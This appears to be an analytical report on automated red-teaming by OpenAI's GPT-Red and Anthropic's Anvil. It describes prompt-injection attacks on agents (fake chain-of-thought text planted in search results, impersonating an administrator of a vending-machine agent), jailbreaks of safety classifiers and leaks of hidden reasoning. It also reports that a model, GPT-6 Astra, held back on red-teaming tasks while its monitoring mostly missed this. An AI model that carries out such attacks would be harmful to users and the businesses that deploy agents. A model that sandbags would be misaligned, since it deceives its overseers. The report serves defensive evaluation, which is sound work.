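*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original contest, which the security company Gray Swan ran in 2025 with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Each scenario let the participant write text in one place, such as a product review, a code comment or an advertisement. The target was an agent that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer.

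An attack succeeded only if it made the agent take a particular harmful action and the agent's final answer gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. For example, an agent checking a user's inbox might mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Participants could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack, which real attackers usually can't. They could also try an attack, see the agent's response and revise the attack before submitting it for judging. They averaged about four attempts per submission.

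The 13% for humans doesn't come from the contest paper. Dziemian and colleagues calculate success as a share of all attempts, which ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also report the share of scenarios in which people broke each model at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on this measure, at 35%, so people must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of the scenarios it faced.

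So OpenAI's 13% may be the average success rate of individual human attacks. It is almost certainly not the share of scenarios the contestants broke. The contest data pairs each scenario with attacks that people wrote, and Wallace and colleagues removed those attacks so that GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red could write new ones. If this reading is right, the headline compares a typical human attack with the best that GPT-Red could produce after many trials, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

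Other differences may have affected the result:

- Most models in the contest ran with their reasoning mode off. OpenAI usually tests its models with it on.
- GPT-5.1 joined the contest only for its last wave, so people had less time to learn its weaknesses.
- The contestants ranged from experts to casual visitors, and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. An average over everyone says little about the best human red-teamers.
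- Contestants had to hide the attack from the user. Wallace and colleagues don't say whether GPT-Red had to do the same.

GPT-5.1 was also easy to attack by the time GPT-Red was ready. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training and found that they succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models.

Wallace and colleagues warn that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is generally better than people. A person might think of a new setting for an attack, or a whole class of attack, that GPT-Red would never try.

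### How much of the lead came from training

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more useful than the one with humans, because GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5. If both models have the same tools and face the same defender, any difference in their results should come mostly from the attack training.

| Attacker | Trained to attack | Can test drafts on the defender | Result against GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
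| Human contestants | Varied | Yes | 13% |
| GPT-5.5, single attempt | No | No | About the same as the humans |
| GPT-5.5 with the query tool | No | Yes | Much better than a single attempt |
| GPT-Red | Yes | Yes | 84% |

The gap between the humans and GPT-Red is 71 percentage points. An untrained GPT-5.5 with one attempt did about as well as the humans, so the whole gap must come from access to the defender, attack training or both. Access accounts for the rise from the second row to the third, and training for the rise from the third to the fourth. Wallace and colleagues show the result for GPT-5.5 with access only in a chart, without a number, so the 71 points can't be divided precisely.

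Training also changed how GPT-Red used its access to the defender. It tended to send more queries than GPT-5.5 did, which alone would have helped it, but it also succeeded more often after the same number of queries. In one example, it wrote a short program to test several versions of an attack at once instead of one by one.

An outsider who wanted to match GPT-Red's result would therefore need both a similar model and a way to try many attacks on the defender without getting caught or blocked. In training, GPT-Red often had access to the defender's probability of producing each piece of text, as well as a record of what the defender did. The probabilities, which the contestants did not have, could help it distinguish drafts that nearly worked from hopeless ones.

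A second test gives cleaner evidence about training. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 attack an agent that ran on the small model GPT-5.4 mini in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. There were ten scenarios, none from GPT-Red's training, and the goal in each was to get the agent to send out private data. Both attackers used the same software. They could choose which scenario to work on next and apply what they learned from one to another.

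GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier scenarios. GPT-5.5 then got stuck, while GPT-Red solved harder ones and used less text. This suggests that attack training matters most when the obvious approaches have failed. However, the test had only ten scenarios and three runs for each attacker, and OpenAI designed the scenarios itself.

### The office vending machine

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working product from another company, an AI-run vending machine that Andon Labs had put in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs tests how well AI agents do real jobs. Its agent, Vendy, talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders new products.

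GPT-Red got a description of Vendy and a simulation to practise in. Its goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to get Vendy to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. After practising, it attacked the real Vendy and achieved all three goals. It changed the price by impersonating a trusted administrator. OpenAI told Andon Labs about the weaknesses, and by July 2026 new safeguards were being tested.

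The test shows that attacks GPT-Red develops in a simulation can work on a real system it only partly knows. The test covered one machine and three goals, which is too few to tell how often such attacks would work. The simulation also closely matched the real agent, and most outside attackers would have to build their own simulation. OpenAI doesn't report any attempt by GPT-5.5 or a human red-teamer on the same goals, so it isn't clear that compromising Vendy required an attacker as strong as GPT-Red.

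### What GPT-Red does less well

GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that develop over several turns of conversation, attacks that use images, and jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues plan to expand its training in all three areas.

The first gap is in back-and-forth conversation, which is odd for an attacker this strong because, as MIT Technology Review notes, human attackers would have few problems with it. A scammer, for example, might chat pleasantly for a while before asking for anything. Meta's attacker for Muse works over as many as five turns, so its simpler design may cover attacks that GPT-Red handles badly, but nobody has published a test of the two on the same task.

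The gap in jailbreaks limits what OpenAI can learn from GPT-Red's results about its models' most dangerous failures. The 84% and vending machine results both concern prompt injection and don't measure how well GPT-Red can get a model to help a user who wants to make a weapon.

OpenAI still uses human red-teamers. One of its methods is to give GPT-Red an attack that a person came up with and ask for every variation it can find. Dylan Hunn, a researcher who helped build GPT-Red, told MIT Technology Review that it explores an attack very persistently once it has discovered one. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University and had no part in the project, called the results promising. She expects human expertise to stay important and would like to know where human testing is needed most.

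### Who first found "fake chain-of-thought"

In its announcement of the work by Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of direct prompt injection, called "fake chain-of-thought". If this is right, GPT-Red can find kinds of attack that people had missed, which would be a much bigger achievement than finding more examples of known kinds.

After MIT Technology Review published its article, researchers outside OpenAI told the magazine that they had come up with a very similar attack at around the same time. It was part of their winning entry in a contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, one of its open models. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by another participant, ndurner, names the entrants as Charles Ye and Jasmine C. They describe their work more fully in *Prompt Injection as Role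 Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), which came out in March 2026, about four months before OpenAI announced GPT-Red.

OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version of the attack before the other team first mentioned theirs in a blog post. That doesn't settle who was first, because the other team must also have found its attack before writing about it. OpenAI later updated its paper, which now describes GPT-Red's discovery as independent and the other team's as concurrent.

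The claim is further complicated by the human contest, held in the last quarter of 2025, where many people were using something similar months before the announcement. Dziemian and colleagues, who included OpenAI employees, sorted the contestants' attacks into 27 strategies. The one they labelled "Fake Chain of Thought" had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, and appeared in nearly 14,000 entries. AI models did much of the sorting, so some of these attacks may have been cruder than GPT-Red's or only loosely related to them.

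GPT-Red may well have found the attack without help, which would be impressive for an automated system. But at least one other team found it independently, so the discovery is weak evidence that GPT-Red finds kinds of attack that people would miss.

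## How Anthropic's Anvil uses Claude to test Claude's safeguards

Unlike GPT-Red, Anvil is an attacker agent built from a general-purpose Claude model, and it mostly attacks the safety classifiers around other Claude models. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making tightly controlled chemicals. Anvil tries to get content that the classifiers should block past them.

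Anthropic used to rely on contractors and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early bounty in which 183 people tried to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten.

Human testers found fewer jailbreaks as the filters got stronger. 智东西 reports that testers worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks in one later bounty on the biology classifiers. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

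A result like that could mean that the filter is strong or that the testers needed more time. Attackers can spend weeks or months on a model after its release, but a developer may have only hours or days to test it beforehand. Anthropic built Anvil to fit much more searching into that time.

### How Anvil works

Anthropic developed Anvil from its earlier Investigator Agent. Researchers can give Anvil's Claude sessions opening hints, and each session then adapts to the defender's replies. The sessions run independently and in parallel, so one that gets stuck on a bad idea doesn't hold up the others.

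Running many sessions improves the odds of success, but probably by less than if the sessions were independent. Every session runs on Claude, so Claude may miss the same idea in all of them. Hints from researchers can help by starting some sessions with approaches that Claude wouldn't have chosen.

Unlike GPT-Red, whose weights hold what it learned in training, Claude can learn during an Anvil session only from the record of that conversation. Each session starts with the same Claude, so a discovery carries over only if researchers pass it on as a hint. The advantage is that Anthropic can switch Anvil from biology to hacking without a long training run.

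Some of Anvil's tools let it find out how the classifier scores a request. These scores can help Anvil in much the same way as the defender's probabilities could help GPT-Red. If Anthropic's human testers couldn't see the scores, part of Anvil's lead over them comes from having better information.

Anthropic's previous best automated attacker could go back to an earlier point in a conversation and continue differently, but unlike Anvil, it couldn't check scores and had no tools for exploring complicated strategies. With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 hacking tasks and the older system completed 75. The new tools probably explain much of the difference, although some could come from a stronger Claude model inside Anvil.

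### The biology test

Anthropic announced the biology result about a month before it described Anvil by name. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic reported that an automated system had met the company's goal for internal red-teaming ahead of schedule.

The test used eight questions from the bounties Anthropic ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Anvil tried each question against three generations of classifiers that Anthropic had used in its products, for 24 pairs of question and classifier. For each pair, Anthropic compared Anvil's best jailbreak with the best one from a person. Anvil's was more severe in 23 pairs and equally severe in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

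Severity roughly measures how much dangerous help the attacker gets, so a detailed, accurate answer to a forbidden question is a more severe failure than a vague one. Anthropic did the grading itself, and it acknowledged when it proposed a framework for rating jailbreaks that the field had no agreed standard. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) adds that Anthropic presented no independent validation, and that a win on this set of challenges doesn't make AI better than human experts in general.

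The score of 23 out of 24 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The 24 pairs contain only eight different questions, so an attacker that is good at one question may win three times. Some of the wins may also have been easy. People in the seven-week bounty found nothing for four of the eight questions, so any working jailbreak would have beaten them there.

The human testers may also have been seeking prizes for universal jailbreaks, which would have given them little reason to spend another week perfecting an attack on a single question. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* explains that the company's standing programme looks for universal jailbreaks, though it sometimes runs narrower contests to test particular classifiers.

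Anthropic ran two further comparisons that address some of these doubts. When it compared Anvil and the human testers at the same number of requests, Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe on average, so its advantage didn't come just from trying more often. Anthropic also compared the two best candidate universal jailbreaks that people had submitted in the latest bounty with three that Anvil had found. Anvil's were more severe on average and in the worst case. With only five jailbreaks, this is modest evidence, but it shows that Anvil could compete at the task the bounty programme was set up for.

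### The hacking tests

The defender fails the biology test if it gives a dangerous answer. It fails the hacking tests if it carries out an attack on practice software, often over many steps, without triggering the classifier.

Anthropic used four sets of tasks. ExploitBench V8 has 41 tasks involving old flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The defender has to use a flaw to make the browser run code of the attacker's choice. In ExploitGym, the defender has to use old flaws in open-source software to read a protected piece of text. The other two sets are Anthropic's own.

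Anvil got a safeguarded version of Claude Opus 5 to complete the great majority of the tasks. To measure the effect of the safeguards, Anthropic also ran the tasks without them. Most tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages without safeguards and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them. In the most extreme case, the safeguards multiplied the number of messages by 28. On ExploitBench, the hardest set, Anvil needed an average of about 2,800 messages per task.

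The safeguards slowed Anvil down a great deal but rarely stopped it. The delay would matter more against a real attacker, who, unlike Anvil, would risk having their account closed. Sending thousands of suspicious messages gives the developer many chances to notice.

Anthropic then brought in outside experts for a test with six tasks and four model endpoints (the access points software uses to reach a model), making 24 task-endpoint pairs. The experts tried 22 of them and reported success in 11.

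Anthropic checked the experts' records and found that 9 of the 11 successes didn't meet its definition, which requires the protected model to carry out every step of the attack. In those nine cases, the experts had used another model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anvil succeeded in all 24 pairs, with the first success in each taking between 0.5 and 3.5 hours.

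| What counts as success | Outside experts | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Another model may help with the attack | 11 of 22 | 24 of 24 |
| The protected model must do every step | 2 of 22 | 24 of 24 |

Anvil outperforms the experts under either definition, but the strict definition cuts the experts' success rate from 50% to 9%, which makes Anvil's lead look much larger.

It therefore matters whether Anthropic held Anvil to the same standard. Anvil's attacker is a capable Claude model running without its safeguards, so it could in principle write some of the attack code and pass it to the defender, much as the experts did with their helper models. 智东西 describes all 24 of Anvil's successes as valid, but it mentions a check of attack records only for the experts. An outside reviewer could settle this by applying the strict definition to both sets of records.

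It also matters when the experts learned of the definition. If they thought helper models were allowed, they had no reason to avoid them, and some of the nine might have succeeded under the strict definition too.

Anthropic has a good reason to use a strict definition. If an unprotected model writes the dangerous code, that code never passes through the classifier around the protected model, so the attack is a poor test of the classifier. But criminals can use any model available to them, so the nine rejected attacks may be a better guide to what real attackers would do.

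The times are hard to compare as well. According to 智东西, two outside teams spent more than 225 hours and sent more than 42,000 requests in a cyber test without finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. Those hours are the combined working time of different people, whereas Anvil's 0.5 to 3.5 hours appear to be elapsed time, during which many sessions could run in parallel.

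The two results also measure different achievements. Anvil could break all 24 pairs by finding a separate way through each, which is easier than finding one approach that works on all of them, so its perfect score doesn't show that it found the universal jailbreak the experts had missed. Anvil did break the other ExploitBench tasks, and the Firefox browser tasks, on which the experts had failed.

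### The test on hidden reasoning

Anthropic also used Anvil on the classifiers that protect Claude's hidden reasoning. Before answering a hard question, a model like Claude can work through the problem in text that the user doesn't see. For example, if a user asks for 17 × 24, the model might work out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, add them, and reply only with 408. Developers have a commercial reason to hide this text, because a competitor could use it to train its own model.

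The researchers wrote maths, science and programming tasks and tested whether an attacker could get the protected model to reveal its hidden reasoning. They scored each leak for completeness and counted it as substantial if the score passed a set threshold.

Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests. Human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many. The experts sent about 2.04 million requests in total, roughly 15 times as many as Anvil did.

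The figure of 235 depends on a single find by each side, so luck could have changed it a lot. A more convincing result is that Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks within 102,200 requests, the number the experts needed to find their first substantial leak.

The number of requests is also a poor measure of effort. The experts took a little over 27 hours to reach their first find, sending about one request per second. That is too many to type by hand, so they must have used software to send many of them. A simple program can send thousands of variations with very little computing power, while Anvil has a large AI model read each reply and plan the next request. Anvil's requests were better chosen, but each one probably took more computing power to produce.

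Anvil's worst finds were more serious than the humans' in the biology test, but in this test the worst leaks each side found were about equally severe. Anvil found leaks with fewer requests and on more tasks than the humans did.

Anthropic then used Anvil's discoveries to build a faster test for new classifiers, based on a library of 79 sessions. Each session pairs a task with a strategy that has already worked. A full evaluation takes about a day, while one that starts from the library takes about three hours and ranks the classifiers in the same order. Newer classifiers have generally been harder to break.

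An engineer who relies too much on the library could end up with a filter that resists the 79 known starting points and little else. Shi and colleagues found a similar problem at Google DeepMind, where Gemini 2.5 resisted old injections much better than new ones. Anvil reduces the problem by adapting its attack during each session, but Anthropic still needs searches that start from scratch.

### What human testers still add

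Anthropic's comparison of attack strategies is the strongest evidence for keeping human testers. Researchers sampled biology attacks by Anvil and by people, had Claude describe the approach in each, and grouped the approaches into 54 strategies.

Of the 54 strategies, 30 appeared in both the human attacks and Anvil's, 18 only in the human attacks, and 6 only in Anvil's. Anvil usually carried out the shared strategies better, with a higher average score on 21 of the 30. The strategies that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those that only people used.

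People therefore explored more widely, while Anvil got better results from the strategies it used. The extra variety is useful even though the average human strategy scored lower. If a developer fixes only the 36 weaknesses that its AI attacker exploits, outsiders can still try the other 18. A strategy that scored badly when one tester used it might also do much better once Anvil has tried hundreds of versions of it. Researchers can give Anvil the human strategies as opening hints, much as OpenAI gives GPT-Red attacks that people devised.

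The counts are approximate. They come from samples, so a strategy found only in people's attacks may also appear in the rest of Anvil's records. The total of 54 also depends on how finely Claude divided the attacks into strategies. If Claude had split one broad strategy into three, the counts would have changed even though the attacks were the same.

Some of the 30 shared strategies may have started as hints from researchers, in which case Anvil was using human ideas rather than coming up with the same ones independently. To measure how inventive Anvil is, Anthropic would have to look only at sessions without hints.

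### Why the underlying model matters

Anthropic found that Anvil usually got past the defender's safeguards more often when a stronger Claude model ran it. This makes results from different months hard to compare. Suppose Anvil breaks a filter in 50% of sessions in March. Anthropic then improves the filter, moves Anvil to a stronger model and gets 50% again in June. The filter may well be better, with the stronger attacker cancelling out the improvement. Anthropic has to test the old and new filters with the same attacking model to measure progress, and use its strongest model to learn how well the new filter would hold up against the best current attackers.

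An agent attacker is also less useful if its underlying model holds back. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks, including red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it. If a model did this while attacking a safeguard, its developer would see few successful attacks and might conclude that the safeguard was strong.

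This happened with another company's model, and Anvil's high success rates give no sign that Claude was holding back in these tests. The risk is greater when an attacker finds nothing. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) raises a similar concern about AI agents that do safety research, and suggests having both people and AI review the results. The researchers could check Anvil by giving it a filter with a known flaw and seeing whether it finds the flaw. Human testers provide another check. If they found a serious jailbreak that Anvil had missed, Anthropic would have a reason to look at what Anvil had been doing.

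## Whether models become harder to attack

In one of OpenAI's test scenarios, a user asks an agent to write an agenda for a youth flag-football camp. The agent searches the web for ideas, and GPT-Red has planted an injection in one of the results. The injection imitates the agent's reasoning and tells the agent to add a line asking families to wire their fees to a certain bank account. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 added the line, while GPT-5.6 recognized the injection and ignored it.

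A developer can respond to an attack like this in several ways. It can train its next model on similar attacks, rewarding the model when it writes the agenda without the extra line, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. It can use the attack to improve a safety classifier, as Anthropic does with the attacks Anvil finds. It can also change the product around the model, as Meta did when it rewrote the instructions for Meta AI. OpenAI has published the most evidence about training, and Anthropic has published the most about classifiers.

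### How well GPT-5.6 resists attacks

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, and Sol is the most capable. In OpenAI's results, failure rates range from almost zero to nearly half.

| Attacks | How often GPT-5.6 failed |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% of attempts (Sol) |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, in the rerun of the human contest | Under 4% of attempts |
| A collection of "fake chain-of-thought" injections | 4.1% |
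| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% |
| Strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

The first two rates are low partly because they are averages over everything GPT-Red tried. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company divides the number of successful attacks by the total number of queries to the defender.

GPT-Red found an attack that worked against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios. This can't be compared directly with its success rate of under 4% against GPT-5.6, which is measured per attempt. The share of scenarios in which it found a working attack against GPT-5.6 is almost certainly higher than 4%. The success rate per attempt has fallen with each release since GPT-5.3, which is a fairer sign of progress.

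Direct injections are probably also easier to resist than indirect ones. The developer's instructions outrank anything the user types, so a model can resist many direct injections by checking who sent the message. Injections in an email are harder to resist, because the agent reading it needs some of the email's content. OpenAI also improved the grading in its direct tests, which gave GPT-Red fewer chances to win by exploiting ambiguous rules.

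Wallace and colleagues designed the last test in the table to be hard. They trained GPT-5.6 on the half of GPT-Red's attacks that worked less often and tested it on the half that worked more often. They also held out of training one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and every task involving coding agents. GPT-5.6's average resistance in these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. It had seen none of these attacks in training, so it must have learned something more general than how to spot particular examples. On the worst set, though, it failed almost half the time. Grading errors may account for some of those failures.

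OpenAI also reports that more than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5 and fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6. Some of that drop may come from how OpenAI chose the attacks. If it picked those that worked best on older models, they would probably do worse against any new model, however it was trained.

The most capable version of GPT-5.6 was not the most robust. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Google DeepMind's researchers had found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, which may explain the order. But Luna did worst on OpenAI's older collection of attacks through search and function calls, so there is no clear pattern.

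### How much of the improvement comes from GPT-Red

Resistance to the attacks in that older collection has increased over several releases. GPT-5.1 resisted 42.3% of them, GPT-5.2 56.8%, GPT-5.4 69.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 91.0%. OpenAI began training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3, which may explain some of the increase, but it also changed many other things between releases. Its smaller experiment, in which only the attacker varied, is better evidence that self-play helps.

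The pattern of improvement is also what one would expect if training against GPT-Red helped mainly with the attacks that GPT-Red was good at. Resistance to fake chain-of-thought attacks, which GPT-Red's early versions used heavily, rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. A general improvement in the model would be unlikely to produce such a large jump against one kind of attack. GPT-Red practised much less on jailbreaks, and in OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. However, that test is rough, and OpenAI treats its results as directional.

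A model can also become harder to attack by doing less. An agent that never opens email, for example, can't follow instructions injected into one. OpenAI reports in its GPT-Red announcement that it tested GPT-5.6 for unnecessary refusals and general ability, and found the model's normal capabilities unaffected. The announcement gives no scores for these tests, so outsiders can't judge how small a loss they would have detected.

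The system card has figures for one area, advanced biology. Sol avoided unnecessary refusals on 98.9% of harmless questions, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5. It gave safe answers to 94.3% of the most dangerous requests, slightly below GPT-5.5's 95.8%. These changes may be unrelated to GPT-Red, but they show that a model can get better at resisting injections while getting slightly worse at refusing dangerous requests.

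The filters around the model have had a more obvious downside. OpenAI says its safeguards against hacking block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity with Sol than with earlier models, and that they can inconvenience ordinary users. The company lets those users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The finding that the model itself lost no ability doesn't account for the filters' effect on customers.

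### How Anthropic's classifiers improved

Anthropic's best evidence concerns the classifiers that stop Claude's hidden reasoning from leaking. It measured them in three ways: by replaying old attacks, by letting Anvil adapt its attacks to each classifier, and by checking how often people extracted reasoning in real use. 智东西 gives these results:

| Measurement | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
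| Requests Anvil needed against Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed against Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success in real traffic against Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success in real traffic against Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The numbers of requests are how many it took for half of Anvil's sessions to produce a substantial leak.

Misses on the replayed attacks fell by a factor of almost 80, but when Anvil could adapt, it needed only about three times as many requests as before. Google DeepMind saw a similar gap when it tested Gemini 2.5 with old injections and then with new ones.

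The results from real traffic are valuable because the attackers were people outside Anthropic, with their own methods and motives. If the classifiers had learned to stop only Anvil, successful attacks in real traffic might not have fallen. But Anthropic cautions that it improved other protections over the same period, so it can't attribute the whole drop to Anvil. It claims only a correlation between better results in Anvil's tests and fewer successful attacks in real use.

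Another possible explanation is that attackers who fail may give up or move to another model, which would change the mix of people still trying. The reliability of the 0% figure for Fable 5.1 also depends on how many attempts Anthropic counted. For example, zero successes in 100 attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

These figures don't show how much Anthropic's classifiers for biology and hacking have improved, though the company has greatly reduced the computation that kind of filter needs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 40-fold reduction compared with a baseline design. Filters that need less computation make it easier for a developer to check every conversation.

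### What a low failure rate means over many attempts

A failure rate that looks small can still give a persistent attacker good odds. The earlier formula for k independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, gives the chance that at least one succeeds. At p = 3.8%, about Sol's rate in the indirect tests, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.962¹⁰, or about 68%, so the attacker has about a 32% chance of at least one success.

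| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 32% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

An attacker would have an even chance of success after about 18 attempts at the higher rate and nearly 1,400 at the lower one. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* similarly notes that a sizeable number of injections would get past GPT-5.6 in hundreds or thousands of attempts.

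Real attempts are not independent, however. Suppose attacks always succeed in 38 of every 1,000 scenarios and always fail in the other 962. The average success rate is still 3.8%, but an attacker facing one of the 962 gains nothing by trying again. Real scenarios are probably somewhere between this case and full independence, so the formula is likely to overstate what an attacker gains by repeating similar attempts on one target.

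An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, so p rises over successive attempts. Anvil often does this. 智东西 reports that more than 84% of Anvil's sessions in the hacking tests included at least five consecutive attempts to find the limit of what the classifier would allow.

An attacker can also try many targets at once. If a scammer sends the same injection to 1,000 people and each person's agent has a 3.8% chance of following it, the scammer can expect about 38 successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Most scammers would do worse than GPT-Red because they couldn't test their drafts on the defender as freely.

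OpenAI also tested the model without the defences that would normally surround it, so Wallace and colleagues say real attackers would succeed less often than the tests suggest. Suppose a filter caught 90% of the injections that fooled the model. The chance of success per attempt would fall from 3.8% to 0.38%, and the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeded would fall from 98% to about 32%. The benefit would be smaller if the filter tended to miss the same injections as the model. Limits on what the agent can do may help even when both fail. TechRepublic recommends requiring a person's approval for payments and data exports, so that fooling the agent isn't enough to steal money or data.

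Developers can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help. This should work better against jailbreaks than against indirect injections, since someone who plants text on a web page doesn't need an account with OpenAI.

Harms that take many steps can be easier for the developer to prevent. OpenAI expects serious help with hacking to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model. If an attacker needed a new jailbreak for each of ten steps, and each had a 50% chance of working with no second try, all ten would work about 0.1% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection because the same approach can work at every step. OpenAI therefore worries more about universal jailbreaks than about ones that work for a single task.

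### Whether models resist only their own developer's attacker

The main objection to these results is that a model trained against its developer's attacker may learn to resist only that attacker. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and Anvil uses Claude to attack Claude. If an attacker and a defender share a blind spot, the attacker won't find the weakness and the developer won't fix it. Tests that use the same attacker would also miss it.

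*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how misleading a developer's own tests can be. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each one. For most of the defences, their developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

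OpenAI and Anthropic know about this problem. Milad Nasr went on to work on GPT-Red, and another of the paper's researchers, Chawin Sitawarin, worked on Anvil. Both systems adapt to the defender, which makes them much better tests than a fixed list of attacks. But adaptation doesn't solve shared blind spots, because an attacker can only try strategies it can generate. In Anthropic's comparison, 18 strategies appeared only in the human attacks.

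OpenAI kept the attacks that people had written for the 2025 contest out of training, then tested GPT-5.6 on them. The model resisted all of them. One attack was first graded as successful, but a human check showed that the grade was wrong. GPT-5.6 also did better than GPT-5.1 on attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which people try to talk a model into granting access without the password. These results make it unlikely that GPT-5.6 has learned to recognize only GPT-Red's style of writing.

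These results are weaker evidence of how well GPT-5.6 would resist people who can adapt their attacks. The contestants wrote theirs before GPT-5.6 existed and couldn't revise them when they failed. Given the experience with Gemini 2.5, a perfect score on old attacks shouldn't count for much. A better test would give skilled people, or an attacker built from another company's model, time to attack GPT-5.6 itself.

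GPT-Red's tests of GPT-5.6 were also limited to final attacks delivered in a single message. Someone who builds up to a request over a long conversation might do better. Anthropic warned in November 2026 that tests using single prompts may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

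### What outside testers found

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. It then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With the blocking filters off, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. With the filters on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of tasks. After OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, that jailbreak's success rate fell to zero.

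The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI improved them between rounds. The institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and seemed to leave the model's ability intact. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

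The institute had advantages that a real attacker would lack. Its testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and immediately see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Their success shows that a search on the scale of OpenAI's can miss universal jailbreaks that skilled outsiders find quickly. It doesn't show that the training against prompt injection failed, because they were testing jailbreaks, which GPT-Red had practised less. Four private red-teaming organizations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says it addressed everything they found before launch.

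Governments have found weaknesses in Anthropic's defences too. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the British institute and its American counterpart tested early versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release. Two expert teams later found no universal jailbreak for Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1 in more than 225 hours of testing, which suggests that these jailbreaks have become harder for people to find. Anvil succeeded on every hacking task in its own comparison, so narrower attacks were still possible.

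An outside study of general jailbreaks found no steady improvement between Claude models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), conducted at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An AI model without safeguards wrote the attacks. A jailbreak counted only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, agreed that the answer was harmful. The table gives the share of requests for which each kind of attack succeeded.

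| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| A single persuasive message | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both kinds together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

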